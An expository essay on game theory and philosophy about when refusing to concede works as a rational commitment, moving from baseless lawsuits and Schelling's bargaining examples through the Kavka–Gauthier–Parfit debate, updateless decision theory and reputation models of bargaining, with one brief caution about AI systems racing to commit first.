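# When refusing to concede is a rational commitment, and how AI agents should read it

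## Why giving up the option to concede can help

People, firms and states sometimes turn down a deal that would leave them better off than the fight or deadlock that follows. The refusal may be a mistake, a bluff, an act of hostility or a commitment. A party makes a commitment when it restricts its own later choices, or changes their consequences, in a way that makes its stated course of action credible. Economists and political scientists have studied commitments since the 1950s, in settings as different as wage talks, lawsuits and nuclear strategy. Their basic result is that a party can do better by giving up its freedom to concede.

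A claimant makes a baseless demand for 10 from a firm. The firm would almost surely win in court, but winning would cost it 30 in legal fees. If this were the only claim the firm would ever face, it should pay the 10. But if it settles, other claimants will hear about it and make equally baseless demands for 10 each.

The firm's reservation value is what it gets if the two sides reach no agreement, here −30, and in a single encounter it should accept anything better than that. The claimant's demand is exploitation in the sense that it leaves the firm worse off than if the claimant had stayed away, and the claimant makes it because it expects the firm to reason this way and give in. A shop with high prices does not exploit its customers in this sense, since a customer who buys is still better off than if the shop did not exist.

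The claimant threatens to go to court to make the firm act, which is compellence, while the firm threatens to fight to stop people from filing, which is deterrence. Resolve is the willingness to bear costs rather than concede, and a firm that would spend 30 to avoid paying 10 has a good deal of it. Whether that money is well spent depends on how many other claims it deters and how large they would have been.

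### How many claims a refusal must deter

Fighting the first claim costs 20 more than settling it, but each later claim it prevents saves 10. If one visible fight deters all other potential claimants, refusing to settle breaks even at two prevented claims and produces a net saving from the third.

Now suppose the fight has only a 50% chance of deterring each prospective claimant, and the firm settles with the rest. The average saving per prospective claimant drops to 5. Refusal breaks even with four prospective claimants and saves money with five or more.

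That second sum is a little generous, because a firm that settles with everyone who brings a claim will soon stop deterring others. If it fights every claim instead, each prospective claimant costs it 15 on average (half of 30), compared with 10 if it simply pays. Fighting therefore costs more than paying, however many claimants there are.

| Later claimants | Settle with all | Fight the first, the rest stay away | Fight the first, half stay away, settle with the others | Fight all who come, half stay away |
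|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| 4 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
| 5 | 60 | 30 | 55 | 105 |
| 10 | 110 | 30 | 80 | 180 |

(Total expected cost to the firm.)

Always fighting saves a firm money only if each claimant stays away with a probability above two thirds, which brings the average cost per claimant below 10. The firm must also recover the cost of the first fight, which raises the required probability to about 73% when there are ten prospective claimants.

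### Why the threat to fight is empty

All of this assumes that later claimants expect a fight, but backward induction gives them a reason not to. In a game where players move in turn, this means working out what the player with the last decision would choose, then reasoning back step by step to the first move.

Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (2005) applies the method to lawsuits of this kind. In the simplest version, a plaintiff whose expected winnings are less than their own trial costs will drop the case at the last step. The defendant foresees this and rejects any settlement offer, however much a trial would cost them, so the plaintiff never sues.

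A baseless claim therefore needs some support, and one kind is a lawyer's fee that the plaintiff pays in advance with no refund. Dropping the case then saves nothing, so the plaintiff will go to trial on any chance of winning at all. Give the claimant in the example a prepaid fee of 4 and a faint hope that the court will err. The game now has two steps:

1. The claimant pays 4 and files, or stays away.
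2. The firm settles for 10, or fights for 30.

At step 2 the firm pays 10 because refusing would cost it 30. The claimant foresees this at step 1 and files, expecting to net 6. The firm may have announced that it never settles, but the announcement doesn't change either of the firm's costs. Rasmusen remarks that such a defendant's threat never to settle would work if the plaintiff believed it, but the plaintiff has no reason to. A threat is credible when the party making it would have a reason to carry it out when the time came.

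Having more at stake does not make a threat credible. In another of Rasmusen's games, a monopolist earns 300 alone, 50 if it shares the market with a newcomer, and 0 if it starts a price war. The threat of a price war would protect 250 of profit if the newcomer believed it. The newcomer enters anyway, because once it has entered, the monopolist earns more by sharing the market than by fighting.

The prospect of future claimants gives the firm a reason to fight that it wouldn't have in a single case. But if everyone knows which claimant is the last, the firm has no reason to fight that one, because there is nobody left to deter. Fighting the claimant before it would then deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first. Formal reputation models avoid this problem because the claimants in them are unsure what kind of firm they face. The firm also doesn't need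 to make a fight certain. The claimant gains 6 from a settlement and loses 4 in a fight, so it stays away if it thinks the chance of a fight is above 60%.

### Binding oneself

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which treats conflict as a form of bargaining. In the opening chapter, Schelling adds that the credibility of a threat may depend on how much the threatener would lose by carrying it out.

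In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any price above $16,000 now costs him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He no longer has to pretend that $16,000 is his limit, because the bet has made it his limit. The seller can accept that price or not sell to him.

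The firm can do the same. Suppose it signs a contract to pay an outsider 25 if it ever settles a baseless claim. Settling then costs 35 and fighting costs 30, so the firm fights at step 2. Because the firm has made settling worse for itself, a claimant who knows about the contract won't bring a baseless claim, and the firm pays neither sum.

The game of chicken has the same structure. Two drivers race toward each other, and the one who swerves loses face. If neither swerves, both may die. The firm and the claimant are in this position before the claimant has paid its lawyer. The claimant holds out by prepaying the lawyer's fee, and the firm holds out by fighting. Suppose that if both give way, they split the demand. The firm's payoff is listed first.

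| | Claimant gives way | Claimant holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm gives way** | −5, 5 | −10, 6 |
| **Firm holds out** | 0, 0 | −30, −4 |

Each side does best by holding out against an opponent who gives way, and worst when both hold out. Either the firm pays 10 or the claimant goes home, and both outcomes are stable because neither side gains by changing its choice alone. The payoffs allow either one, and whichever side binds itself first decides between them. The claimant binds itself by prepaying the fee, and the firm by signing its contract before any claimant has paid. A commitment leaves the other side with what Schelling, borrowing a term from accident law, calls the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision.

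In Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), two rivals each decide whether to claim an asset worth V. Neither can go first, and both lose c if they clash. If nothing distinguishes the rivals, each claims with probability V/(V + c), and fighting wipes out the asset's whole value, leaving each with an expected gain of zero. With Myerson's figures of V = 99 and c = 1, they clash about 98% of the time. A shared understanding of who owns the asset is enough to prevent this, because the other rival then expects a clash if it makes a claim. For the firm, a settled view among local lawyers that such suits yield nothing could serve the same purpose as a contract.

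### What a commitment needs in order to work

Schelling points out that obstinacy helps only before the other side has committed itself to its threat. Once the claimant has prepaid its lawyer, a firm that binds itself not to settle guarantees a trial that hurts both sides. This favors claimants, because they choose when to sue. Rasmusen suggests that this advantage may be one reason large firms keep salaried lawyers. If salaries have already covered 25 of the 30 it costs to fight, going to trial costs only 5 more, which is less than a settlement of 10. But the firm also pays those salaries in years without a claim.

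The other side must also know about the commitment. Rasmusen's example is the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which automatically destroys the world if anyone explodes a nuclear bomb. It is worse than useless unless the enemy knows about it. Similarly, a firm that secretly resolves never to settle gives up flexibility and gains nothing. A firm that says "if I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else" is pledging its reputation, and Schelling notes that the pledge holds only if outsiders can observe both the opening position and the outcome. Offering to keep the settlement confidential is therefore a good counter-move for the claimant.

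The other side also has to believe the commitment. Myerson argues that adversaries must understand a deterrent policy in enough detail to judge whether its maker has followed it, because vague terms tempt the maker to deny that they apply in a given case. A commitment to a principle is easier to believe than a commitment to an amount. In Schelling's wage example, a union can hardly hold firm on $2.07½ an hour, but it can hold firm on "cost-of-living increases" that happen to come to $2.07½. "We never pay baseless claims" has the same advantage over "we never pay more than 7". Its weak point is the word "baseless", because a clever claimant will argue that their claim is an exception, and the firm, facing a bill of 30, has a strong incentive to agree.

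Finally, the commitment must be hard to undo. The outsider gets nothing from the contract if the firm fights, so the firm can pay a small fee to be released and then settle. Schelling saw this problem in the house-buyer's bet and suggested betting with many people at once, because it would be hard to renegotiate with all of them. Another option is to contract with a partner whose business depends on never renegotiating. Car insurers come close to this. An insurer can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private driver can, because everyone sees that it has a reputation to protect in the next accident.

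Few devices meet all of these conditions. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and he described most of the available methods as ambiguous or unsure. Governments sometimes try to commit themselves by stirring up public opinion that will punish any concession, a tactic later theorists analyze in terms of "audience costs". Commitment is also risky. If two parties bargain by post and each signs a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, they end up with no deal.

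The party making a threat can use these methods as well as the victim. Schelling imagines a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. The claimant's prepaid lawyer is as sound a commitment as any the firm could make, so a party's real commitment doesn't show whether its demand is fair.

### Three meanings of "rational"

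Whether the firm's refusal is rational can depend on whether the question is about the act, the policy or the character behind it.

Considering this case alone, fighting the claim once the claimant has filed is not worthwhile, because it costs 30 and conceding would cost only 10.

A policy of fighting all such claims can leave the firm better off, even though the firm loses 20 in every fight, if enough claimants stay away. The firm may misjudge whether enough will.

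An owner's character matters because a firm can reconsider its policy. If it fights only when the calculation favors fighting, claimants have reason to look for a case in which it would settle. Suppose instead that the owner cannot stand being cheated, and that settling any baseless claim hurts him as much as losing 25. Settling for 10 then feels like losing 35, so he fights, even without a contract that makes him. But Rasmusen observes that indignation has limits, and that a plaintiff can lower the demand to stay within them. This owner would still pay just under 5, which leaves the claimant a profit of almost 1 after its fee. If the hurt were equal to losing more than 26, no demand he would accept could cover the fee, and claimants would stay away.

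Temper can help the plaintiff too. In Rasmusen's version of the lawsuit with malice, a trial costs the plaintiff 14 and offers a one-in-ten chance of winning 100, so an unemotional plaintiff would drop the case. A plaintiff who gets pleasure worth a tenth of whatever the defendant loses is willing to go to trial, and so collects a settlement of about 31.

A disposition like this is worth having if the claims it deters would have cost more than the fights it causes. It is hard to acquire on purpose, and Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* warns that becoming fanatic or impetuous "would be a high price to pay" for convincing threats. The indignant owner will fight the last claim before he retires, even though nobody is left to deter. He may also mistake a fair claim for a baseless one and spend 30 resisting a debt he owes.

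## Whether it is rational to keep refusing after deterrence has failed

The owner who fights his last claim before retiring has nobody left to deter. Some philosophers have thought that he may be acting rationally all the same, and their argument is short:

1. It can be rational to become someone who refuses whatever the cost.
2. If it is rational to become such a person, it is rational to act as one.
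3. So a costly refusal is rational even when it no longer deters anyone.

The hardest test for this argument is a one-time demand that nobody else sees, because a reputation for refusing is worth nothing there. Suppose the owner will close the firm tomorrow. A single claimant has paid the lawyer's fee of 4 and filed a baseless claim, and nobody else will ever learn the outcome. Settling still costs the firm 10, and fighting still costs 30.

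### Becoming someone who refuses

In this case, a disposition to refuse can benefit the owner only by keeping this one claimant away, so the claimant has to notice it before filing. The owner loses nothing if the claimant recognizes that he will refuse, but if the claimant misreads him, the owner loses 30, when an owner willing to concede would have lost 10.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a one-off encounter, which he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, in which the disposition does benefit the person who has it. A robber threatens to start shooting a householder's children unless the householder opens a safe full of gold within five minutes. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the householder hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family to stop them from describing his car. If the householder refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that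 he means it. The householder swallows a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time, and reels about saying "I love my children. So please kill them." Neither threats nor torture can now make him open the safe, so the robber's best option is to flee.

The drug works because the robber can see its effects. Parfit then imagines people who are all "transparent", meaning they cannot deceive one another, and argues that each of them would probably do well to become a "threat-ignorer", who ignores threats even when that makes things worse for him. Real people can deceive one another to some extent, and everyone would like to be taken for a threat-ignorer, so ignoring a threat of minor harm is weak evidence of how a person would respond to a threat of serious harm.

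Another question is whether a rational person can become a refuser just by deciding to. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Kavka (1978) considers a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, since its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spies. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka concludes that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to, but a deterrent intention also changes what other people do, and if it succeeds, the intended act never takes place.

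Kavka then argues that a rational and morally good agent cannot form this intention. The agent can pledge to retaliate, but a rational intention has to rest on reasons for the act itself, and the agent knows that the reasons against retaliating are conclusive. The owner has a similar problem. If he can work out in advance that he would have no reason to fight, he can't simply decide to become someone who would fight anyway. He needs a drug, a temper or a different view of what is rational. Kavka expects few real cases to fit these conditions exactly, because bluffing is usually a promising alternative.

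Premise 1 therefore holds for some one-off demands, provided that the owner can acquire the disposition and the claimant can see it in time.

### Acting as one

Kavka's later toxin puzzle separates forming an intention from acting on it. In the version retold in *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994), a rich scholar will pay a person a million dollars at midnight if that person sincerely intends to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin causes a day's misery but no lasting harm, and the scholar is very good at reading intentions. By morning the money has either arrived or not, so drinking gains the person nothing.

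Kavka thinks drinking the toxin cannot be rational. Gauthier thinks it is, because people who know they wouldn't drink it can't form the intention to, so they never get the million dollars. He thinks rational people should not have to overcome their own rationality to get what they want.

In the 1980s Gauthier applied the same reasoning to deterrence. As *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) summarizes his argument, intending to retaliate is rational because it serves the agent's ends, and if the intention is rational, so is the act. Gauthier added that nobody could consistently accept a deterrent policy while rejecting the actions it requires.

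Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, saw no inconsistency, because the two judgments are about different acts: "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, adds that a deterrent policy doesn't strictly require retaliation. Being ready to retaliate protects the agent, and any retaliation that follows is an unwelcome side effect. Likewise, the owner's readiness to fight might have deterred the claimant from filing, but fighting after the claimant has filed protects nothing.

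But if the owner is the indignant man who cannot stand being cheated, he wants to fight more than anything else. Lewis grants that such an act is rational in a minimal sense, since it satisfies a desire the agent has. It still doesn't serve the agent's desires as a whole if the implanted desire fits badly with the rest.

Parfit's main counterexample to premise 2 involves two transparent people on a desert island. One always carries out his threats, and he enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, who believes that ignoring threats is always rational. Later the bomber briefly forgets this and threatens to kill them both unless the other man hands over a coconut. The man refuses, and the bomb goes off. Parfit accepts that becoming a threat-ignorer was rational, because it was almost certain to free the man at small risk. But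 he holds that refusing to hand over the coconut was irrational, because it was disastrous for the man and better for no one.

Gauthier at first held that even this refusal was rational. He later held that it was rational only if the agent had reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made their life go better, which a fatal explosion would normally rule out. Parfit responded by changing the story so that the man would have died long ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition has made his life go better overall, but it still makes no sense for him to die for a coconut just before being rescued.

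Gauthier could have said instead that the disposition must be good for the agent at the time of acting. That deals with the coconut case, but it would also make it rational to break a promise whenever someone could do so secretly and profitably. This would conflict with Gauthier's larger aim of showing that keeping promises is rational.

I find Parfit and Lewis convincing on premise 2.

 The owner's readiness to fight may have been worth having, and spending 30 on this last claim is still a mistake.

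### What Gauthier gave up

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier withdrew his defense of carrying out failed threats. His new test is whether keeping a commitment leaves someone better off than never having made it. Suppose a farmer promises to return a neighbor's help with the harvest. Once the neighbor has helped, keeping the promise only takes work, but the farmer is still better off than if he had made no promise and harvested alone. Someone who carries out a failed threat normally ends up worse off than if he had never made it. If the owner had committed himself to fighting and the claimant sued anyway, fighting would cost him 30, whereas without the commitment he would have paid 10.

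Gauthier allows for some costly fights by assessing them as part of a policy. Suppose a firm faces ten prospective claimants, and its policy of fighting deters eight of them. It spends 60 on two fights instead of 100 on ten settlements, so each fight passes the test because the policy has saved money. But Parfit's rescue party is a problem here too, since the firm keeps what it saved on the eight deterred claims whether or not it fights the last claim.

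Gauthier also rules out what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the threatener if they failed. If one fight cost the firm 200, it would wipe out everything the policy had saved, so a rational owner could not sincerely adopt a policy of refusing "whatever the cost".

The philosopher Edward McClennen defends a related idea called resolute choice, in which an agent makes a plan and sticks to it even though its preferences when it acts would otherwise favor dropping it. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that the agent must be able to defend the plan both when making it and when carrying it out. A dieter may be able to do this, because their earlier and later selves can both gain from the diet. The owner's later self gains nothing from a fight that deters nobody, so resolute choice gives the one-off refusal little support.

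### Choosing the policy that others predict

Gauthier's retreat has a drawback, which he illustrates with another harvest. A farmer gets 5 from harvesting alone. Exchanging help with a neighbor has a 0.8 chance of being worth 8 to him and a 0.2 chance of being worth nothing, which averages 6.4. He learns the outcome only after the neighbor has helped. The neighbor gets 10 if the farmer returns the help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 without the exchange. If the farmer promises to return the help only if things turn out well for him, the neighbor would get 8 on average, which is less than 9, and will turn him down. To get the 6.4, the farmer has to be someone who would return the help even after learning that the exchange is worth nothing to him.

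An agent following updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, would choose to be that farmer. It picks the policy that looks best before it learns which situation it is in, then carries it out even in situations where the policy loses. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, leads to similar choices for a different reason. If someone predicts an agent's choice by working through the agent's own reasoning, the prediction and the choice will match, so the agent should choose as though it were deciding both.

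Both theories favor refusing threats when threateners predict well, because someone who foresees a refusal has no reason to make the threat. The agent refuses because refusing is part of the best policy, whether or not it acquired a special disposition, so this case for refusing doesn't rely on premise 2.

The value of a policy of refusing depends on how accurately the claimant predicts the owner's response. Suppose the claimant is right with probability p, whether the owner would pay or refuse, and files only after predicting a settlement. An owner who would pay loses 10p on average, and an owner who would refuse loses 30(1 − p). The owner who would refuse loses less on average when p is above 75%.

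| Accuracy of the claimant's prediction | Average loss of an owner who pays | Average loss of an owner who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 12 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 3 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 |

In general, refusing makes sense only if the bomber's predictive accuracy exceeds the harm from the fight divided by the sum of that harm and the loss from conceding. If death is a million times as bad as losing a coconut, refusing to hand over the coconut makes sense only if the bomber's predictions are right more than 99.9999% of the time. If slavery is 80% as bad as death, refusing to be a slave requires an accuracy of only about 56%. A man who refused slavery but gave up coconuts would do well in a single encounter, though the bomber might come back for another coconut every day.

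An accurate prediction is not enough to make refusing rational if the prediction would have been the same whatever the owner's policy. A claimant who sues every firm with more than fifty employees may be right nine times out of ten just because most such firms settle. This claimant would have sued the owner in any case, so the owner loses 30 by refusing and only 10 by paying.

The philosophical dispute is about the owner whom a good predictor wrongly expected to give in. At 90% accuracy this happens to one refuser in ten, who then loses 20 more by fighting than by paying. Defenders of the policy view accept this loss because the same policy keeps him from being threatened in the other nine cases. But this owner faces only one claim, and the other nine cases are things that might have happened to him. Parfit asks of an agent whose deterrent threat has failed, "why should she remain faithful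 now?" Defenders answer that predictors learn to threaten agents who would give in at this point. Both sides can accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether to judge the refusal from before the demand or after it.

### When the threatener is equally firm

If the owner can gain by being predictably stubborn, so can the claimant. A claimant might adopt a policy of filing and going to trial whatever the owner is likely to do. An owner who responds to other people's policies will pay that claimant. If both sides are firm, they end up at trial, like two drivers in a game of chicken who both refuse to swerve.

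Parfit's definitions show a symmetry between ignoring threats and fulfilling them. In *Reasons and Persons*, he notes that a threat-ignorer can be a special kind of "threat-fulfiller", one who has threatened to ignore other people's threats. In his island example, the slave frees himself only because the bomber has "foolishly" not threatened to disregard any change in the slave's dispositions.

One reply is that the payoffs of fulfilling threats and ignoring them change differently as each policy becomes more common. Parfit observes that a threat-fulfiller gains most when nobody ignores threats and nothing when everybody does. Threat-ignorers gain only by avoiding a loss, but they keep that benefit as long as there are threat-fulfillers. With the numbers here, always suing is profitable only if more than 40% of firms pay. Gauthier similarly suggests that threats might be altogether irrational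 among fully rational people, who may answer a would-be threatener with a policy of resistance.

This is a good reason to expect fewer threats in a population that learns. It doesn't help two parties who are both already committed when they meet. That danger grows if AI systems race to commit first. Parfit himself warns that becoming firm could be better for each person whatever the others do, but leave everyone worse off if they all did it.

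The owner can limit the damage by refusing only some of the time, since a chance of just over 60% that he will fight is enough to deter a claimant who responds to incentives. If he fights with a probability of 61% and a claimant files anyway, his expected loss is 22.2, which is less than the 30 he would lose by always fighting but more than he would lose by paying.

### Telling a threat from an offer

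Another reply to the symmetry objection is that the owner only wants to be left alone, while the claimant wants the owner's money. On this view, an agent should refuse demands that would leave it worse off than if the other party had stayed away, and treat all other demands as ordinary bargaining. Without a limit like this, a buyer who refuses every price above the one he prefers could claim to be resisting threats.

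Parfit instead calls a declared intention a threat if acting on it would be worse for both sides, and a warning if it would be worse only for the target. A policy of refusing does little to deter warnings, because the other party has no reason not to carry them out.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose a partner will not cooperate without the largest share of the proceeds. This demand is a threat by Parfit's test if walking away would hurt both partners, but it is an offer by the no-interaction test as long as the smaller share is worth more to the other partner than working alone.

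The answer can also depend on when the interaction begins. Once the claimant has prepaid the lawyer, going to trial is no longer a sacrifice, so when the claimant says they will do it, they are giving a warning. Before paying the fee, the same claimant would have gone ahead with the case only in the hope of a settlement.

Even the meaning of "stayed away" can be unclear. In one of Gauthier's examples, two farmers have always shared the upkeep of a lane. One decides to stop contributing, reasoning that the other needs the lane and will maintain it anyway. The other threatens to let it fall apart. Suppose the lane is worth 10 to each of them and costs 6 to maintain. If the threat works, the first farmer goes back to paying half and ends up with 7. That is more than the 4 he would have had if the other farmer had never lived there and he had maintained the lane alone, the same as if they had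 carried on as before, and less than the 10 he would have had if the other farmer had kept quiet and done all the work. Whether the threat leaves him worse off therefore depends on which of these cases counts as the other farmer having "stayed away".

If the baseline is no contact, fair claims can also count as exploitation. A driver who compensates an injured pedestrian is worse off than if the pedestrian had stayed at home. The pedestrian is not exploiting the driver, because a person with a good case would go to court even against a driver who was certain to fight. But a claimant who is too poor to sue may have an equally good case and still depend on the driver giving in. To tell that claim from a baseless one, the driver has to ask who owes what to whom, which can't be worked out from the payoffs alone.

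## Stubbornness as a reputation in bargaining

Most owners who refuse a baseless claim will stay in business and face more claimants, who will have heard how the earlier ones fared. A costly fight could therefore pay for itself by changing what later claimants expect. Backward induction undermines this reasoning. Fighting the last claimant can't influence any later ones, so the owner has no reason to do it, and the same logic then applies to each earlier claimant, back to the first.

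Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974) gave this problem its usual form. A chain has branches in several towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that hurts both. Every rival can see what happened in earlier towns. Common sense suggests that the chain should fight the early rivals to frighten off the rest, and share only the last few markets, but backward induction implies that it should never fight. Selten thought that a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain how people behave in such games.

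Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, attributed the result to a different assumption, that the chain's preference for sharing is common knowledge. The induction works only if everyone knows this preference, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A rival that certain learns nothing from experience, so even after watching the chain fight ten price wars in a row, it still expects the chain to share the eleventh market.

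### How a little doubt restores deterrence

In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the rivals suspect that the chain might follow a rule of fighting everyone. In Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), a companion article in the same journal issue, they suspect that the chain might enjoy a price war. In both models, the rivals may be facing a committed type, a player who never gives way, and an ordinary chain can profit by imitating one.

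Kreps and Wilson trace one case in detail. A rival gains ½ if the chain shares the market and loses ½ in a price war, so it stays out when it puts the chance of a war above 50%. An ordinary chain gets nothing by sharing, loses 1 in a war, and earns more than 1 in any town where the rival stays out. The rivals start with a 10% belief that the chain is committed. What happens depends on how many rivals are still to come:

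- With five or more left, even an ordinary chain would fight for certain, because sharing once would prove it ordinary and bring in every later rival. The rivals foresee this and stay out.
- With four left, an ordinary chain might give in, but the overall chance of a war is still 80%, so the rival stays out.
- With three left, an ordinary chain would fight only a third of the time. The overall chance of a war drops to 40%, and the rival enters. If the chain fights, the belief that it is committed rises from 10% to 25%.
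- With two left, a rival who has seen that war can gain nothing on average by entering, and sometimes stays out. A second war would raise the belief to 50%.
- An ordinary chain always shares with the last rival, if that rival enters.

A fight is evidence of commitment only when an uncommitted player might have given in. Any chain would fight early on, so a price war then would leave the rivals' belief that the chain is committed at 10%. That belief changes only near the end, when an uncommitted chain might give in.

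The minimum probability of commitment needed to deter a rival halves with each additional rival still to come. Even if rivals see only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is committed to fighting, they stay out while more than ten of them remain. Milgrom and Roberts find something similar in their version of the model. As the perceived chance of commitment shrinks toward zero, the chance that fighting deters rivals stays well above zero, while price wars become very rare. So a bargainer may be willing to carry out a threat even if nobody has seen it carried out.

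Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that deterrence can work even when every rival knows the chain is ordinary, if they aren't sure that the other rivals know it too. Each rival then fears that the chain will fight to deter the others.

Reputation has limits in these models, one of which is the firm's patience. A chain that earns 2 from each town it keeps to itself will give in to the first rival if it cares about the next town less than a third as much as the present one. The firm facing baseless claims has a different problem, because fighting a claim costs it 20 more than settling, while each claimant it deters saves it only 10. Kreps and Wilson found that early challengers still stay away in this kind of case, though play near the end becomes more complicated.

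Observers also have to take a fight as a sign of toughness. Kreps and Wilson describe an equilibrium in which the next rival would take a price war as a sign of weakness, so even a chain that likes fighting shares the market. The equilibrium is consistent because nobody ever fights, so nothing contradicts the rival's belief. They exclude it as not very sensible by assuming that fighting never makes a rival think the chain is less likely to be committed. That assumption is reasonable for business rivals who know each other's trade, but less safe for strangers.

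### When both sides may be stubborn

Kreps and Wilson also consider a single rival who returns repeatedly and might itself be committed to entering. Both sides now have a reputation to protect, and they may fight even if it is nearly certain at the outset that both are ordinary. Each round of fighting hurts both sides, but the first to give way reveals that it is ordinary and loses the rest of the game.

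Abreu and Gul (2000) built a theory of bargaining on this idea in *Bargaining and Reputation*. Suppose Ada and Ben have to divide a profit of 1 and get nothing until they agree.

1. Either of them may be a committed type, which in this model means someone who always demands the same share, accepts anything at least as good and rejects everything else. Both know how likely the other is to be committed.
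2. Ada states her demand. Ben accepts it or makes a demand that is incompatible with hers, so that the two add up to more than 1.
3. An uncommitted player chooses which demand to make, and so which committed type to imitate.
4. If the demands are incompatible, a war of attrition follows. Each waits for the other to concede, which means accepting the other's whole demand, and waiting costs both of them because they would rather have the money sooner.

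Neither side proposes meeting halfway, because offering a compromise amounts to surrender. A committed Ada would never offer one, so by doing so Ada would reveal that she is uncommitted. Ben might still be committed, and he would now have every reason to act as if he were. Roger Myerson had shown in a 1991 textbook that when only one side might still be stubborn, and offers come quickly, the other side gives in almost at once. For the same reason, once both sides have made their opening demands, Abreu and Gul's result doesn't depend on who makes offers when, as long as both can make them often. In the standard theory of the economist Ariel Rubinstein, by contrast, a bargainer gains by being able to respond faster than the other.

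The argument depends on the committed types being completely rigid. Abreu and Gul give the example of a type that demands a certain share but would accept anything above 80% of it. Ben could then test Ada with a lower offer without surrendering, and the result might not hold. Many people who say "not a penny less" are probably like this.

### How fast each side gives in

In the war of attrition, each player concedes at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving up. If Ben conceded faster than that, Ada would always wait, and if he conceded more slowly, she would give up immediately.

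Call the players i and j, let a be the share each demands, and let r be the discount rate, at which money loses value for a player as time passes. Player i could concede now and get 1 − a_j. Waiting costs i a fraction r_i of that amount per period, or r_i(1 − a_j). If j concedes, i gets a_i instead of 1 − a_j, which is a gain of a_i + a_j − 1. The cost of waiting equals the expected gain when

j's concession rate = r_i(1 − a_j) / (a_i + a_j − 1).

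So Ben's rate of concession depends on Ada's impatience, not his own. The more impatient she is, the faster he has to concede to keep her willing to wait.

Only uncommitted players concede, so each player's reputation for commitment grows the longer they hold out, until only a committed player could still be holding out. Abreu and Gul prove that both reputations must reach this point at the same moment. If Ada's got there first, an uncommitted Ben would see that she will never concede and would give up at once. An uncommitted Ada would expect that and refuse to concede just before it, but then holding out wouldn't have raised her reputation as assumed. The player whose reputation would take longer to reach this point catches up by conceding at the very start with some probability.

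### A worked example

Ada and Ben each demand 0.6 and have a discount rate of 0.1. Ada is committed with probability 0.1, and Ben with probability 0.01.

Conceding would give either of them 0.4, so each loses 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 per period by waiting. Whoever outlasts the other gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Each therefore concedes at a rate of 0.04/0.2 = 0.2 per period.

At this rate, Ada's reputation is complete after ln(10)/0.2, or about 11.5 periods. Ben's would take ln(100)/0.2, or about 23. To finish when she does, he concedes at once with probability 0.9. If he holds out instead, the chance that he is committed jumps from 0.01 to 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, and the two are level. (The 0.9 is the chance before anyone knows Ben's type. A committed Ben never concedes, so an uncommitted one does so about 91% of the time.)

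An uncommitted Ada expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and an uncommitted Ben expects 0.4. If they had started with equal reputations, both would have expected 0.4, so Ada gains 0.18 from Ben's belief that there is a 10% chance she is committed.

She can lose this advantage by asking for too much. If the chance that she is committed stays at 0.1 and she demands a share of 0.7, Ben concedes at once 78% of the time and her expected payoff is 0.64. If she demands 0.75, her expected payoff falls to 0.61. At 0.8, Ben never concedes at once, and she expects only the 0.4 she could have had by accepting his demand. The more a player demands, the less the other gets by conceding and so the less he loses by waiting, which makes her reputation grow more slowly.

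Impatience weakens a bargainer in the same way. If Ada demands 0.6 but has a discount rate of 0.2, Ben has to concede twice as fast, and his reputation is complete in 11.5 periods instead of 23. This eliminates her advantage, even though she is ten times as likely as Ben to be committed.

### What holding out tells an observer

An observer should become more confident with each period of refusal that the players are committed. If Ada is committed, she is certain to still be refusing after t periods. The overall chance that she is still refusing by then, whether committed or not, is e^(−0.2t). By Bayes' rule, the chance that she is committed, given that she is still refusing, is her initial 0.1 divided by e^(−0.2t), or 0.1 × e^(0.2t). The same formula applies to Ben if he does not concede at the opening moment.

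| Periods of holding out | Belief that the refuser is committed | Chance that the fight lasts this long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (just after the opening) | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 22% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 33% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 74% | 0.2% |
| 11.5 | 100% | 0.1% |

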